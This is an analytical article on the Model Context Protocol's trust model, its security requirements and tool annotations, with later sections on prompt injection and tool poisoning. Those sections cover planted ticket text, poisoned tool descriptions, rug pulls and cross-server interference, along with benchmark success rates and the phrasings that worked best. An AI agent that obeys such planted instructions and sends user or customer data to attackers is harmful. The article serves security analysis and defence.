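# Trust defaults and the inspection of tool calls in protocols that connect AI agents to tools

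## How an agent calls a tool, and whom each party has to trust

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard for connecting applications built on large language models to outside data and software. A language model only produces text, so it needs other software to turn some of that text into actions, such as looking up an order or sending a message. An agent is a language model that such software runs in a loop, letting the model choose tools, call them and read the results. A tool is any function the agent can call this way, such as a database query. MCP specifies how a program describes its tools to an agent and how the two exchange requests and answers.

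Tool calling is older than MCP. OpenAI offered "function calling" to developers in 2023, but a connector written for one company's models did not work with another's. ITmedia's *「MCPはもう特別な存在ではない」* (2026) calculates that connecting n models to m services took n×m separate integrations, and that a shared protocol, which each side implements once, brings the number down towards n+m. For ten applications and fifty services, that means 60 implementations instead of 500. But a company knows what is in a connector it wrote itself, and when it uses a ready-made one it has to trust both a stranger's program and the stranger's description of it.

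David Soria Parra and Justin Spahr-Summers, two engineers at the AI company Anthropic, began work on the protocol in the summer of 2024, and Anthropic released it as open source on 25 November 2024. Anthropic's rival OpenAI adopted it in March 2025, and Google announced support a month later. In December 2025 Anthropic gave the protocol to the Agentic AI Foundation, a fund under the Linux Foundation that Anthropic, OpenAI and the payments company Block had co-founded.

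Growth since then has been steep. *Two Years of MCP Builders* (Soria Parra and Delimarsky, 2026) reports more than 700 million downloads of the protocol's software development kits (the libraries programmers use to build for it) in the 30 days to 23 November 2026, against somewhat more than 90 million in November 2025. The running total has passed 5 billion. These figures overstate the number of people involved, because automated build systems download the same library repeatedly. Tool calls are a closer measure of actual use. According to ITmedia's *MCPは「AIとツールをつなぐ」で止まらない 共同開発者が語ったこれまでとこれから* (2026), Anthropic's Claude models were already handling over 1.2 billion tool calls a month through MCP-compatible integrations in early 2026.

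### The parties to a call

A company might use an AI support agent that can read customer tickets, query the customer database and send email. An employee types requests to it in an application on her computer.

That application is the host. It runs the model (usually by calling it over a network), shows the employee what happens and manages the connections to servers, the programs that offer the tools. Here there are three servers, one each for tickets, the database and email. For each connection, the host creates a client, the part of the host that communicates with that server using the protocol.

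The model is missing from this list because it is not a party to the protocol. According to the architecture guide of the Model Context Protocol (2026) project, the standard covers only the exchange of context and leaves the use of the model up to each application. The protocol therefore does not govern the most important step, which is choosing which tool to call and with what arguments.

The Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) gives the host most of the responsibility. The host controls which connections exist, obtains the user's consent and enforces security policy. It also keeps the full conversation. Servers should receive only the information they need and not be able to see into one another.

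The host is the first party the employee has to trust, and she has to trust it broadly, because she sees only what it shows her of the agent's work. If the host shortens a tool call to "Sending email", she does not learn the recipient or the contents, and the protocol does not prescribe any particular interface that would show them to her.

### One call, message by message

The employee writes: "The customer in ticket 4812 says we charged her twice. Please check and reply." Before the model can do anything with this, the host has to know which tools exist. Its client asks the ticket server:

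```json
{ "jsonrpc": "2.0", "id": 1, "method": "tools/list" }
```

The format is JSON-RPC 2.0, a general convention for calling a function in another program. The `id` pairs each answer with its question. (A real request also carries a block of metadata, omitted here and shown further on.) The server replies with its tool definitions:

```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 1,
  "result": {
    "resultType": "complete",
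    "tools": [{
      "name": "read_ticket",
      "description": "Return the full text of a support ticket",
      "inputSchema": {
        "type": "object",
        "properties": { "ticket_id": { "type": "string" } },
        "required": ["ticket_id"]
      }
    }],
    "ttlMs": 300000,
    "cacheScope": "private"
  }
}
```

The description explains in plain language what the tool does, and the input schema defines its arguments. The last two fields let the client reuse the list for five minutes and forbid shared caches from storing it.

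The host accepts the server's description of a tool on trust. Whoever runs the server wrote both the tool and the description, and the protocol passes on the description without checking it against what the code does. The Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026) notes that the protocol also does not verify the names and versions that servers and clients give for themselves, and it advises against basing security decisions on them.

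The host now merges the definitions from all three servers and puts them into the model's context, which is all the text the model receives as input. *MCP in production* (Kearns, 2026) explains that this typically happens again with every request to the model, because the model's interface keeps no memory between requests. One GitHub server with 40 tools added roughly 10 to 15 kilobytes of schema per turn. Hosts with many servers can instead load definitions as needed, which the project calls progressive tool discovery.

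The model picks a tool by its name, description and schema. It can pick badly without any attacker in the picture. Kearns cites a GitHub workflow whose only job was to scan local file changes, in which the model called a repository search tool 342 times in a single run, 58 percent of all its tool calls. In the support example, the model sensibly produces a request for `read_ticket`. This is still only text. The host can refuse it or ask the employee first; otherwise the client sends it on:

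```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 2,
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "read_ticket",
    "arguments": { "ticket_id": "4812" }
  }
}
```

The server also has to trust the caller. It can check that the arguments fit the schema and that any credential the caller presents is valid, but it cannot check that anybody wanted the call. The conversation stays with the host, which is good for the employee's privacy, but without it the server cannot distinguish her request from one the model made for some other reason, because both arrive as the same JSON.

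The server runs the tool and answers:

```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 2,
  "result": {
    "resultType": "complete",
    "content": [{
      "type": "text",
      "text": "You charged my card twice in May. Please refund one payment."
    }],
    "isError": false
  }
}
```

The host adds the text to the context and runs the model again. The model may next generate a call to look up the customer's payments in the database, then another to send her an email. The loop ends when the model generates a reply to the employee without a tool call.

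When a tool fails, Model Context Protocol's *Tools*, the specification page on this exchange, recommends that clients pass the error message to the model so that it can correct itself and retry. The model therefore reads error messages written by the server, too. A server may also answer a call with `"resultType": "input_required"`, which asks the host to put a question to the user before the call can finish, for example to confirm a refund. The server words the question, so the employee is relying on the server as well as on her host.

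### Why the model cannot tell data from instructions

The text in ticket 4812 came from a customer, or from someone else who found the support form. It is now in the same context as the company's standing instructions, the employee's request and the definitions of three servers' tools. Suppose the sender had added a sentence below the complaint telling the agent to look up other customers and email their details to an outside address. If the model did so, the sender would have carried out a prompt injection, which means planting text in content a model reads so that the model follows it as an instruction. The sender could do this without a password or access to the company's network.

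SQL injection is a related problem, in which an attacker types a fragment of a database command into a form field. Engineers reliably prevent it by sending the command and the values to the database separately. The database parses the command first, so it doesn't treat the values that arrive afterwards as part of the command.

Language models have no such separation. Everything in the context reaches the model as one sequence of tokens, or word fragments. The host can label passages by origin, and developers train models to give more weight to the company's instructions than to the contents of a tool result. This helps, but the label is itself part of the input, and the model's tendency to follow it is learned from examples and has exceptions that nobody can list in advance. The JSON field `"type": "text"` specifies how the host should handle the content but doesn't indicate whether anyone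 should obey it.

Even with better labels, a deeper difficulty would remain, because the employee wants the ticket to influence what the agent does. "Please refund one payment" is a customer's request inside a piece of data, and the agent's job is to act on it within company rules. Whether a request like this is legitimate or malicious depends on who may ask for what, which the agent can't determine from grammar. Training can make successful injections rarer, which is worthwhile, but a deployer would be mistaken to plan as though the rate were zero.

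The model's acceptance of text also weakens the separation between servers. By design, the ticket server cannot call the database server or read its replies. But the ticket server's text is in the same context as the database tool's definition, and the model can call both servers, so text from one can influence the model's calls to the other.

### Local servers and remote servers

A host can reach a server through two standard transports. The Model Context Protocol's transport *Overview* (2026) gives messages the same meaning on both, so a sentence planted in a ticket works equally well over either. The transports differ in who runs the server program and what that program can access.

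A local server runs on the employee's own machine. The Model Context Protocol's *stdio* (2026) describes a method in which the client launches the server as a subprocess and the two exchange messages, one per line, over standard input and standard output, the text channels that an operating system gives to every process. The server takes any credentials it needs from its environment. Unless someone restricts it, the server normally has the same access to files as the person who started it, so adding a local server amounts to installing a program, even if its tool definitions describe a narrower purpose.

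A remote server is an independent process, often on another company's machines, that serves many clients at a single web address. The Model Context Protocol's *Streamable HTTP* (2026) has the client send each message as a separate HTTP request. The server answers with one JSON object or with a stream that can carry progress reports before the final result. A remote server cannot directly access the employee's files, but its operator sees every argument the agent sends, including any customer data the model includes, and can change the program at any time without anyone at the employee's company installing anything.

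According to the Agentic AI Foundation (2026), MCP originally connected a single application, such as Claude's desktop program, to a local process. The March 2025 revision added remote servers and an authorization framework.

### The stateless revision of July 2026

The first design became awkward when servers moved onto the web. Client and server used to start with a handshake in which they exchanged protocol versions and capabilities, and a remote server could then issue a session identifier that the client repeated on later requests. If a busy service running many copies of the same server used sessions, its operator had to route each client's requests to the copy that held its session data, or keep that data in a store that all the copies shared.

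The revision of 28 July 2026, which carries the version number 2026-07-28, removed the handshake and the session. Each request now brings along what the server needs to process it, in the metadata block left out above:

```json
"_meta": {
  "io.modelcontextprotocol/protocolVersion": "2026-07-28",
  "io.modelcontextprotocol/clientInfo": {
    "name": "SupportDesk",
    "version": "1.0.0"
  },
  "io.modelcontextprotocol/clientCapabilities": {}
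}
```

"Stateless" means that the server infers nothing from earlier requests, even on the same connection. In their release post, the Model Context Protocol (2026) maintainers emphasize that this lets any request go to any copy of a server. The same release tightened authorization and put method and tool names into HTTP headers for intermediaries to use. Server operators have reason to be cautious about the `clientInfo` entry, because it is optional and any program can identify itself as SupportDesk.

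Applications may still need to keep state between calls. If the email server keeps a draft, it now returns a handle, perhaps `draft_83f1`, which the model passes back as an ordinary argument in the next call. Kearns warns against treating possession of a handle as proof of permission to use it. The handle passes through the model's context, where other text can influence what the model does with it, so the server has to check on every call that the caller owns the draft. SecurityWeek's *New Enterprise-Ready MCP Specification Brings New Security Challenges* (2026) describes a general shift of critical security responsibilities from the protocol to developers and platform operators.

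Version 2026-07-28 was still current in late November 2026. *A More Predictable Release Cycle for MCP* (Delimarsky and Soria Parra, 2026) sets 30 March 2027 as the target date for the next version, with two releases a year planned from then on. Older servers that expect the handshake are still in use, and the specification describes how clients that support both generations can detect which one a server uses. A company that connects to servers it did not build should expect to encounter both.

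## What the protocol requires, what it recommends and what it leaves open

Developers write hosts and servers from the Model Context Protocol specification, which uses words such as MUST and SHOULD to mark how strictly each rule binds them. According to its opening page, these words have a technical meaning only when they appear in capitals. That meaning comes from BCP 14, a convention that many internet standards share. A MUST is an absolute requirement, while a SHOULD is a recommendation that a developer may set aside for a good reason after weighing the consequences. A host that sets one aside on those terms still conforms.

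The same page lists principles of consent, privacy and tool safety. One is that hosts must obtain explicit user consent before invoking any tool, with "must" in lower case. The Model Context Protocol's detailed page on tools does use capitals, and the corresponding rule there is that there SHOULD always be a human in the loop who can deny a call. A host that runs every call without asking therefore goes against a stated principle of the protocol but breaks none of the capitalised requirements on the tools page.

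The main security rules for tool calls in version 2026-07-28 fall into three groups:

| Status | Rule | Whose job | Could the other side detect a breach? |
|---|---|---|---|
| MUST | Validate all tool inputs | Server | Partly, by sending arguments that break the schema |
| MUST | Implement proper access controls | Server | Partly, by attempting a forbidden call |
| MUST | Limit the rate of tool calls | Server | Partly, by sending a great many |
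| MUST | Sanitize tool outputs | Server | No, because the tools page does not define the term |
| MUST | Return structured results that fit the tool's output schema, if it has one | Server | Yes |
| MUST | Treat annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server | Client | No |
| SHOULD | Keep a human in the loop who can deny calls | Host | No |
| SHOULD | Ask the user to confirm sensitive operations | Client | No |
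| SHOULD | Show the user a tool's inputs before sending them | Client | No |
| SHOULD | Check results before passing them to the model | Client | No |
| SHOULD | Log tool use for audit | Client | No |
| Unspecified | Which servers count as trusted | Nobody's | No rule to break |
| Unspecified | Whether anyone inspects the traffic | Nobody's | No rule to break |

Most of the hard requirements apply to servers, and they mainly protect the server and the data behind it from bad callers. For example, the customer database has to check that a customer number is a number and that this caller may see the record. An honest operator would probably do that anyway, and a dishonest one can ignore the requirement. The steps that would protect the employee from a dishonest server happen on her side of the connection, in the host and its clients, and nearly all of them are recommendations.

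Some of the server rules are also vague. In web programming, sanitizing text usually means removing or neutralising the characters that a browser would run as code. There is no equivalent set of characters for text that a language model reads, because a planted instruction can be ordinary English. The ticket server could strip invisible characters from ticket 4812, leave the planted sentence in place, and still claim to have complied. "Proper" access controls are also open to interpretation, and the protocol makes authorization optional.

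The MCP specification includes normative security requirements, as the MUST rows show, although Mohiuddin claims in an individual Internet-Draft (a document that anyone may submit to the body that standardizes internet protocols) that it has none. The claim is closer to the truth as a complaint that the requirements are vague, since two developers could read "sanitize tool outputs", build servers that behave quite differently and both believe they had complied.

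The points the protocol leaves open are arguably more important than those it requires or recommends. The one MUST on how clients treat a server's claims depends on whether the server is trusted, but the specification doesn't define a trusted server, explain how a server becomes one or list any. HTTP headers now carry tool names, so an intermediary can block a tool without opening the message. The company still decides whether to install an intermediary and whether it reads the arguments.

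### Why the protocol cannot enforce its own principles

The project acknowledges below its list of principles that "MCP itself cannot enforce these security principles at the protocol level". TechInformed, a trade publication, reported in August 2026 that the project keeps this position in the latest version.

For example, suppose the agent has drafted a reply to the customer in ticket 4812 and the email server receives a call to send it. Under the principles, the employee should have consented. The server receives only the call, so it can't tell whether she did. The maintainers could add a field in which the host states that a user approved the call, but a careless host would fill it in even without approval, and the server couldn't check it.

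A client can apply other rules by checking the messages it receives, without having to trust anyone's account of what happened elsewhere. When a user logs in through an authorization server, the service that issues access tokens, the client receives a code that it exchanges for a token. The Model Context Protocol (2026) now requires the client to validate the issuer named in the reply before redeeming the code, which stops it from confusing one authorization server with another. Another rule covers tool definitions, in which a server may mark an argument, such as a geographic region, for the client to copy into an HTTP header. If the marking is malformed, a client using HTTP must drop that tool from the list and keep the others.

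The concession is correct about consent, which takes place on a screen and in somebody's head, but it doesn't explain why the approval rule is only a SHOULD. The maintainers made the rule on annotations a MUST, even though nobody outside a client can observe how it treats them either. A test laboratory could still check both rules by connecting a host to a dummy server, offering a tool and watching whether the host asks before calling it.

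A better reason for the softer wording is that some agents run overnight with nobody to ask. A draft extension for file transfers, which the Model Context Protocol project opened for comment in November 2026, covers this case by having the host get the user's approval before it sends a file or, when no user is present, apply a policy for the agent that determines whether the transfer may go ahead. The maintainers could write a comparable MUST for tool calls, requiring either a person's approval or a policy that permits the call. Policies could still be lax, but a host with neither approval nor a policy would no longer conform to the protocol.

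### Four annotations and their cautious defaults

A host that wants to ask only about risky calls has to know which calls are risky, and its main source is the server. Since the revision of March 2025, a server has been able to attach annotations to a tool definition, which are its own statements about how the tool behaves. Besides a display title there are four, each of them true or false. In *Tool Annotations as Risk Vocabulary*, a blog post of March 2026, the Model Context Protocol maintainers explain what each is for:

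| Annotation | Meaning when true | Default | What a client might do when it is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | The tool does not modify its environment | false | Skip the confirmation dialog |
| `destructiveHint` | Changes may destroy something as well as add to it | true | Warn the user before the call |
| `idempotentHint` | Repeating the call with the same arguments is safe | false | Retry after a failure |
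| `openWorldHint` | The tool deals with an open range of outside parties | true | Check the output for untrusted content |

The defaults assume the worst. The definition of `read_ticket` had no annotations, so a host that follows the defaults must suppose that reading a ticket could delete data, do further damage if repeated and bring back material from strangers. Most of that is false, and the employee may get a confirmation prompt for looking up a complaint. The author of the ticket server can spare her the prompt by adding two lines:

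```json
"annotations": {
  "readOnlyHint": true,
  "openWorldHint": false
}
```

The first line is accurate. The second is defensible because the tool queries only the company's own ticket database, but it is dangerous because customers and strangers write the database's contents. The maintainers acknowledge that `openWorldHint` depends heavily on where a server runs. "External" may mean outside the company's network or just outside the machine. They advise treating anything classed as external to a tool as a possible source of untrusted content, but that wouldn't help here because this server's author considers the database internal. An honest author can therefore attach an annotation that leads a host to apply less scrutiny to the text containing the planted instruction.

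The defaults protect less in practice than they seem to. Annotations are optional, many servers ship without them, and clients vary in how strictly they apply the pessimistic values. The defaults also apply only when a server omits an annotation, so a server whose tool deletes files can override the cautious default by sending `readOnlyHint: true`.

### The dispute over what an untrusted hint is worth

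The designers noticed this problem before adopting the annotations. During the review of the original proposal, Spahr-Summers, one of the protocol's two inventors, agreed that the information would be very useful if a client could trust it, but wondered "how a client makes use of this flag knowing that it's not trustable". Basil Hosmer, another participant, argued that clients should ignore all annotations from untrusted servers, even the title.

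They compromised by making every annotation officially a hint, requiring clients to treat hints as untrusted by default, and leaving each client free to rely more on hints from servers it has reason to trust. The documentation of the project's TypeScript development kit gives clients less discretion. Model Context Protocol's *ToolAnnotationsSchema* advises clients never to base decisions about tool use on annotations from untrusted servers, which is close to what Hosmer wanted.

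Hosmer seems right to include the title. If a host shows titles in its approval dialogs, a server could call a deletion tool "Refresh view", and the user would approve a deletion when the dialog described a refresh. The maintainers, however, consider titles harmless because they think the worst outcome is a bad display name.

The defaults also strengthen Spahr-Summers's objection. All four default values are the cautious ones, so a server that sends `destructiveHint: true` tells a host that applies the defaults nothing new about the tool. Only a value that differs from the default can change what such a host does, and every such value presents the tool as safer than the default assumes. A host can't accept that claim from a server it doesn't trust. For a careful host, behaviour hints from untrusted servers are therefore almost useless. Hints are mainly useful between parties that already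 trust each other, such as a company's host and the servers its own engineers run. A careless host that ignores the defaults might still benefit from an honest warning.

The compromise depends on clients distinguishing trusted servers from untrusted ones, but the maintainers admit in the same post that most clients still treat installation itself as the trust signal and make no further distinction. A host only receives annotations from servers that somebody has connected it to. If being connected makes a server trusted, the MUST never applies, and a server from an unknown publisher is trusted as much as one the company wrote itself.

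Clients also make limited use of the hints in other ways. As of March 2026, the maintainers knew of no client that let users filter tools by annotation or showed annotations as context in its approval prompts. The closest feature in production was GitHub's read-only mode, which about 17 percent of its users had turned on. The maintainers attribute this partly to a split among users. Developers of autonomous agents see confirmations as friction and rely on sandboxes, environments that restrict what a program can reach, while large companies want many more annotations than exist.

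### Proposals for trust and sensitivity labels

The existing annotations describe a tool once, in its definition, so they can't describe a particular result. A tool that reads tickets, for example, may return only a complaint in one call and a stranger's instructions or a card number in the next. Several proposals would fill this gap. Changes to MCP go through Specification Enhancement Proposals (SEPs), and according to the March post, five of these concerned annotations or related capabilities. Three would each add a single hint, for secrets, unsafe output or trust. A fourth would add a broad set of annotations for governance and user interfaces.

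The most ambitious proposal is SEP-1913, "Trust and Sensitivity Annotations", by Sam Morrow of GitHub and Robert Reichel of OpenAI. According to Morrow's November 2025 summary in the discussion of the Model Context Protocol's *SEP-1862*, it would label requests and results as well as tools. Labels could mark a result as sensitive, private, from the open world or suspected of malicious activity, and could state where the data came from. For mixed results, such as a page of search hits, the server could label each item separately. Propagation rules would keep a sensitivity label attached to data as it moves through the rest of the session.

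With such labels, the ticket server could mark the customer's text as open-world content and the database server could mark payment records as private. The host could then detect that both were in the context when the model tried to send an email, and require the employee's approval. The labels would be useful here because the servers are only passing on a stranger's words, and their operators have no reason to withhold the label. Against a hostile server, the labels would work no better than the present hints, since both are the server's statements about itself. The labels also wouldn't make the model better at resisting the planted instruction. They would only help the host recognize when one might be present.

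SEP-1862, also by Morrow, would add preflight checks so a server could describe a specific call before running it. This suits tools whose risk depends on their arguments, such as a tool that can both read and delete files.

None of these proposals is part of the protocol yet. Model Context Protocol's *Specification Enhancement Proposals (SEPs)*, the official index, listed 32 final and 4 accepted proposals in May 2026, none of them a trust or sensitivity label. As of July 2026, Model Context Protocol's *Tool Annotations Charter* listed both SEP-1913 and SEP-1862 as drafts, meaning that each had a sponsor and was under informal review. The interest group that discusses them can recommend changes but not adopt them, and it lists as an open question whether results should carry annotations at all. The GitHub user kapil8811 offered a Python implementation of SEP-1913 to an experimental repository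 in *added initial scaffolding files with python ref SDK*, and the request was still open in April 2026.

The project's regular timetable requires every proposal to be final two and a half months before its release, which would be mid-January for the March 2027 version. The maintainers say the first cycle differs slightly from this, but a proposal that isn't ready will wait for a later release.

### Who has to supply the guarantees

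The maintainers think guarantees should come from systems that can enforce them. In the March post, they write that a company that needs to be sure a tool can't send data out should use network controls or a sandbox. They ask whether each proposed annotation is a hint or a contract. If its value depends on its being true, they want the guarantee enforced in the authorization layer, the transport or the runtime, where software can block a forbidden action regardless of the server's annotations.

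According to Model Context Protocol's *Security Policy*, the project's development kits don't protect a client from a malicious local server that it has started, and companies that run local servers with reduced privileges have to enforce the isolation themselves. For checks while an agent is running, the project's Security Interest Group names interceptors, components that can examine messages in transit, as the primary enforcement point.

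This is sound engineering, because a network rule that blocks unknown addresses works even when the model has been fooled and the server gives false information, while a `true` in a JSON file does not. But it only describes where safety could come from, and thousands of developers and administrators decide whether to put such controls in place. The maintainers' remark about installation shows that most client developers had not done even the modest task of distinguishing one server from another.

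The US National Security Agency (NSA) report *Model Context Protocol (MCP)*, published in May 2026, compares MCP to early web protocols, which were also flexible and underspecified. The agency considers MCP's security uneven and "highly dependent on implementation discipline rather than protocol guarantees". It found that many implementations leave out authentication and that many keep no logs or record only minimal data. It also found that a server the user has already approved can often gain new capabilities without anyone asking the user again.

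The NSA's examples support the verdict to different degrees. The Coalition for Secure AI (2026), an industry group, distinguishes traditional threats that AI and MCP amplify from new attack vectors. The NSA describes a vulnerability in MCP Inspector, a program for testing servers, which let attackers run code through crafted messages until version 0.14.1 fixed it. That was an ordinary programming error, and stricter protocol text would hardly have prevented it. Stricter text could do more about name collisions. When two servers both offer a tool called `search`, a host may call the wrong one, and an attacker can choose a name to cause this. The specification at most recommends that tool names be unique within a server, and only recommends that clients combining several servers tell their tools apart, for instance with a prefix. The maintainers could make both rules a MUST, and a test could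 easily check them.

Part of the NSA's criticism is out of date. The agency worked from the November 2025 version, which still had sessions and let servers send clients unsolicited requests. Akamai, a company that sells network security, concluded that the July 2026 version eliminates session hijacking at the protocol level, unsolicited prompts from servers and weak authentication methods. If Akamai is right, the revision fixed several of the specific problems the NSA raised but made the agency's general complaint more apt by leaving more of the security work to developers.

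The NSA also recommends strengthening the protocol with cryptographic signatures inside the JSON messages, expiry times and protection against replay. MCP currently relies on an encrypted connection, which protects a message between two endpoints but not inside an intermediary that decrypts it. A signature from the server would let the client detect changes made in transit, and an expiry time would limit the reuse of old messages. Neither would have helped with ticket 4812, because the ticket server would have put a valid signature on the result that contained the planted sentence. The maintainers make the same point about files in their draft extension. A matching checksum confirms that the bytes are the ones the server meant to send, but the file can still be harmful.

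Under that draft, a client may attach its credential only to transfers that go to the MCP server's own web origin, and it must refuse redirects. It can enforce both rules by checking an address. The rules on where a file may be sent are less settled. A malicious server can direct an upload to a public address that it controls, and the host asks for the user's approval before it knows the address. The draft recommends a list of permitted destinations, but whether to make the list mandatory is still an open question. A client could enforce the list just as mechanically, but somebody would have to maintain it, and legitimate uploads would fail when it is incomplete.

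The NSA and the maintainers disagree more about how to describe the protocol than about what a company should do. The NSA advises companies to use sandboxes, filter outgoing traffic, validate parameters and keep thorough logs, and the maintainers point to much the same controls. The NSA is right that the present text leaves too much to discretion, and several SHOULDs could become MUSTs without requiring anything impossible. But the maintainers are also right that even a much stricter text would not show that a server's code matches its description or that a user understood what she approved.

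### Function calling and Agent2Agent

Other ways of connecting agents to tools leave similar decisions open. In the basic form of function calling that OpenAI and other model vendors offer, an application's developer writes the tool definitions and sends them to the model with each request. The model returns a function name and arguments, and the developer's code decides whether to run the function. No human is required to approve the call. The default is safer than MCP's in one respect, because the definitions don't come from a third party unless the developer copies them from one. Tool results are as exposed as in MCP. If the developer's function fetches ticket 4812, the planted sentence still reaches the model.

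Agent2Agent (A2A), a protocol that Google introduced in April 2025, connects agents to other agents. An agent publishes an Agent Card, a JSON document that describes its skills and the authentication it requires, and other agents use the card to decide whether to give it work. The publisher may sign the card, so a caller can check who issued it and whether anyone has changed it since. But the skills on a card, like the annotations on an MCP tool, are the publisher's own description of its software. A caller sees even less of the work than an MCP host does, because the caller cannot see the other agent choose or call its tools.

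## Tool definitions as text the model obeys

A tool definition can change what an agent does even if the agent never calls the tool, because every tool's description, including any written by a stranger, is in the model's context before it chooses its first call. *Jumping the line* (2025), a post by the security company Trail of Bits, calls this "line jumping" because a hostile server can influence the agent before there is any tool call for a safeguard to stop.

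Suppose the company with the support agent adds a fourth server, from an outside publisher, that translates messages. The definition of its `translate_text` tool describes the translation correctly but also includes an instruction to send email to an address the publisher chose. The customer in ticket 4812 writes in English, so the agent has nothing to translate. But when the employee asks for a reply, the model may call the email server's tool with the publisher's address as the recipient. An investigator would then find a valid call in the email server's log and nothing in the translation server's, and would probably start with the email server even though the instruction came from the translation server.

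### Who controls the text, and when

Tool poisoning is prompt injection placed in a tool definition. In the simplest case, an attacker publishes a useful server with malicious text already in a tool definition and waits for people to install it. The text is there when users approve the tool, so anyone who reads the whole definition has a chance of noticing it.

Reviewing a tool's definition before approval doesn't protect against later changes to it, often called rug pulls. A company's reviewer may correctly accept a harmless definition, and the server may then send a different one weeks later. The publisher may have planned the change, or someone may have taken over the publisher's account. The Model Context Protocol specification lets a server's tool list change over time, and its page on tools doesn't require the host to compare versions or ask for approval again.

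The translation tool is an example of interference between servers, where a definition from one server changes how the agent uses another server's tool. This can happen even if the email server's operator is entirely honest. The interfering text may have been in the definition from the start or added in a later change. Review is harder because a definition can be dangerous even if its own tool can do very little. A translation tool with no access to customer data looks harmless, but its definition influences the model of an agent that does have that access.

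### What twelve frameworks let through

Many developers don't write the code between MCP and the model. They use a framework, a library for building agents that fetches the tool definitions and puts them into the context. *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks* (Shaikh and Montaruli, 2026), a study for a November 2026 workshop, tested whether this layer stops hostile text. The study ran 18 models through eleven frameworks and, as a baseline, through OpenAI's programming interface with no framework, which the paper counts as a twelfth framework.

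In each trial, the researchers connected the agent to a benign server with five tools for files and web requests, and to a malicious server with poisoned tool definitions. They planted a secret in a folder, gave the agent an ordinary request, and recorded its tool calls and any traffic to a web server that stood in for the attacker's. The trials covered 45 attack scenarios, for a total of 9,720 combinations.

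The study identifies three fields that carry a server's text to the model without validation: the tool's description, the descriptions of individual arguments in its input schema, and the tool's response. The response arrives only after a call and belongs to the separate problem of injection through tool results. Of the 45 scenarios, 26 used the tool's description.

Under a broad definition of success, the attacks succeeded in 2,113 of the 9,215 trials that produced a verdict, or 22.9 percent. In 255 trials the secret verifiably reached the attacker's web server, and in another 487 the agent contacted that server without sending the secret. The remaining 1,371 were counted as successes because of a tool call the agent issued, such as one that read a planted file or contained the attacker's address. Most of those calls went to the hostile server's own tools, which recorded the calls but sent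 nothing onward, so they could not have produced web traffic. The 255 confirmed leaks therefore probably understate the harm, but the 2,113 successes include many cases in which it is unknown whether a secret would have leaked.

Eight of the eleven frameworks had success rates between 23.4 and 26.1 percent. The baseline had 25.3 percent, so on average these eight added no measurable protection. Three others differed, though none of them inspects the text:

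| Framework | Attack success | Reason the researchers give |
|---|---|---|
| AG2 | 4.6% | The part that runs tools rarely completed the outgoing call, although the model still requested it |
| Pydantic AI | 16.6% | It refuses to register two tools with the same name, and 14 scenarios reused a legitimate name |
| smolagents | 34.4% | It presents tools to the model as Python code and checks calls very little |

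Shaikh and Montaruli also read the frameworks' source code. They found no framework that checks tool descriptions for instructions, limits their length or compares a new tool list with the previous one.

The success rate for a single model typically varied by about 10 percentage points across the eight similar frameworks and the baseline, and by 36.5 points for Llama 4 Maverick, so the choice of framework can matter once a company has settled on a model. The test code also influenced the results. In five frameworks, the researchers merged the two servers' tool lists and kept the hostile definition when names collided, because the frameworks' adapters would otherwise have failed or dropped one definition. A developer using the unmodified adapters might have avoided some of the attacks because the adapter crashed.

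Applications can do more than the libraries underneath them. In *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection*, Huang, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested seven MCP clients and found that five had no static validation, meaning they didn't check the text of tool definitions before the model received it. They conclude that the choice of client matters more than the choice of model, which is nearly the opposite of what Shaikh and Montaruli conclude. But six of the seven clients used the same model, so the test can show differences between clients but can't establish that these are larger than the differences between models.

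### Whether newer models resist better

The main earlier measurement is *MCPTox* (August 2025), for which Wang, Gao and colleagues wrote poisoned definitions to go with 45 real MCP servers and their 353 tools. The paper reports 1,348 test cases, but its own breakdown by type of attack adds up to 1,497, and Huang and colleagues cite the benchmark with 1,312, so the exact size is uncertain.

For each case, Wang and colleagues put a poisoned definition into the model's context beside the real server's tools, gave the model a harmless request and recorded which call it chose. They counted an attack as successful only when the model chose a legitimate tool to carry out the hostile instruction. The benchmark therefore mainly measures interference, judged by the calls models chose, whether or not those calls would have worked.

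Across 20 model settings (16 models, four of them tested with reasoning both on and off), the attacks succeeded 36.5 percent of the time on average. The rate was highest for OpenAI's o1-mini, at 72.8 percent. The most effective type of attack, with a success rate of 46.7 percent, altered an argument, such as the recipient of an email, without changing which tool the model chose. Even Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which refused most often, did so in fewer than 3 percent of cases.

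In a side experiment, Wang and colleagues took hostile instructions that another benchmark had placed in tool results and moved them into tool descriptions. Almost none worked on Qwen3-8b, the model they tested. They argue that a bare command among dozens of definitions gives the model no cue for when to act. The poisoned definitions that worked were phrased as standing rules tied to a particular situation, so a reviewer should be suspicious of any sentence that sets conditions for using other tools.

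The two studies overlap in several model families:

| Developer | Wang and colleagues, 2025 | Shaikh and Montaruli, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude 3.7 Sonnet 34.3% | Sonnet 4.5 14.5%, Sonnet 5 1.9%, Opus 4.8 1.5%, Fable 5 0.4% |
| OpenAI | GPT-4o-mini 61.8%, o1-mini 72.8% | GPT-OSS-120B 38.1%, GPT-5.5 12.4% |
| DeepSeek | V3 56.5%, R1 70.9% | R1 3.6%, V3.2 44.0% |
| Mistral | "Mistral" 8.3% | Large 2 21.6%, Large 3 43.7% |

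The rates in each row can't be read from left to right as progress. Both studies tested a model named DeepSeek-R1, but its rate was 70.9 percent in one and 3.6 percent in the other. The studies used different attacks, and Shaikh and Montaruli count a call only if the framework sent it. They also didn't measure how well each model completed the same tasks without poisoned definitions, so a model that often fails to produce working tool calls would look resistant in their results.

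Comparisons within the 2026 study are safer. Anthropic's newer models did much better than its older ones, which weakens Wang and colleagues' suggestion that more capable models are more vulnerable because they follow instructions better. Mistral's models got worse from one generation to the next, and DeepSeek's V3.2 did far worse than the older R1. Amazon's Nova Pro had the highest rate, 49.7 percent. The most likely explanation for the differences between generations is that newer models do better when their developer has worked on the problem. Shaikh and Montaruli note that all their scenarios come from published techniques, which may have appeared in some models' training data.

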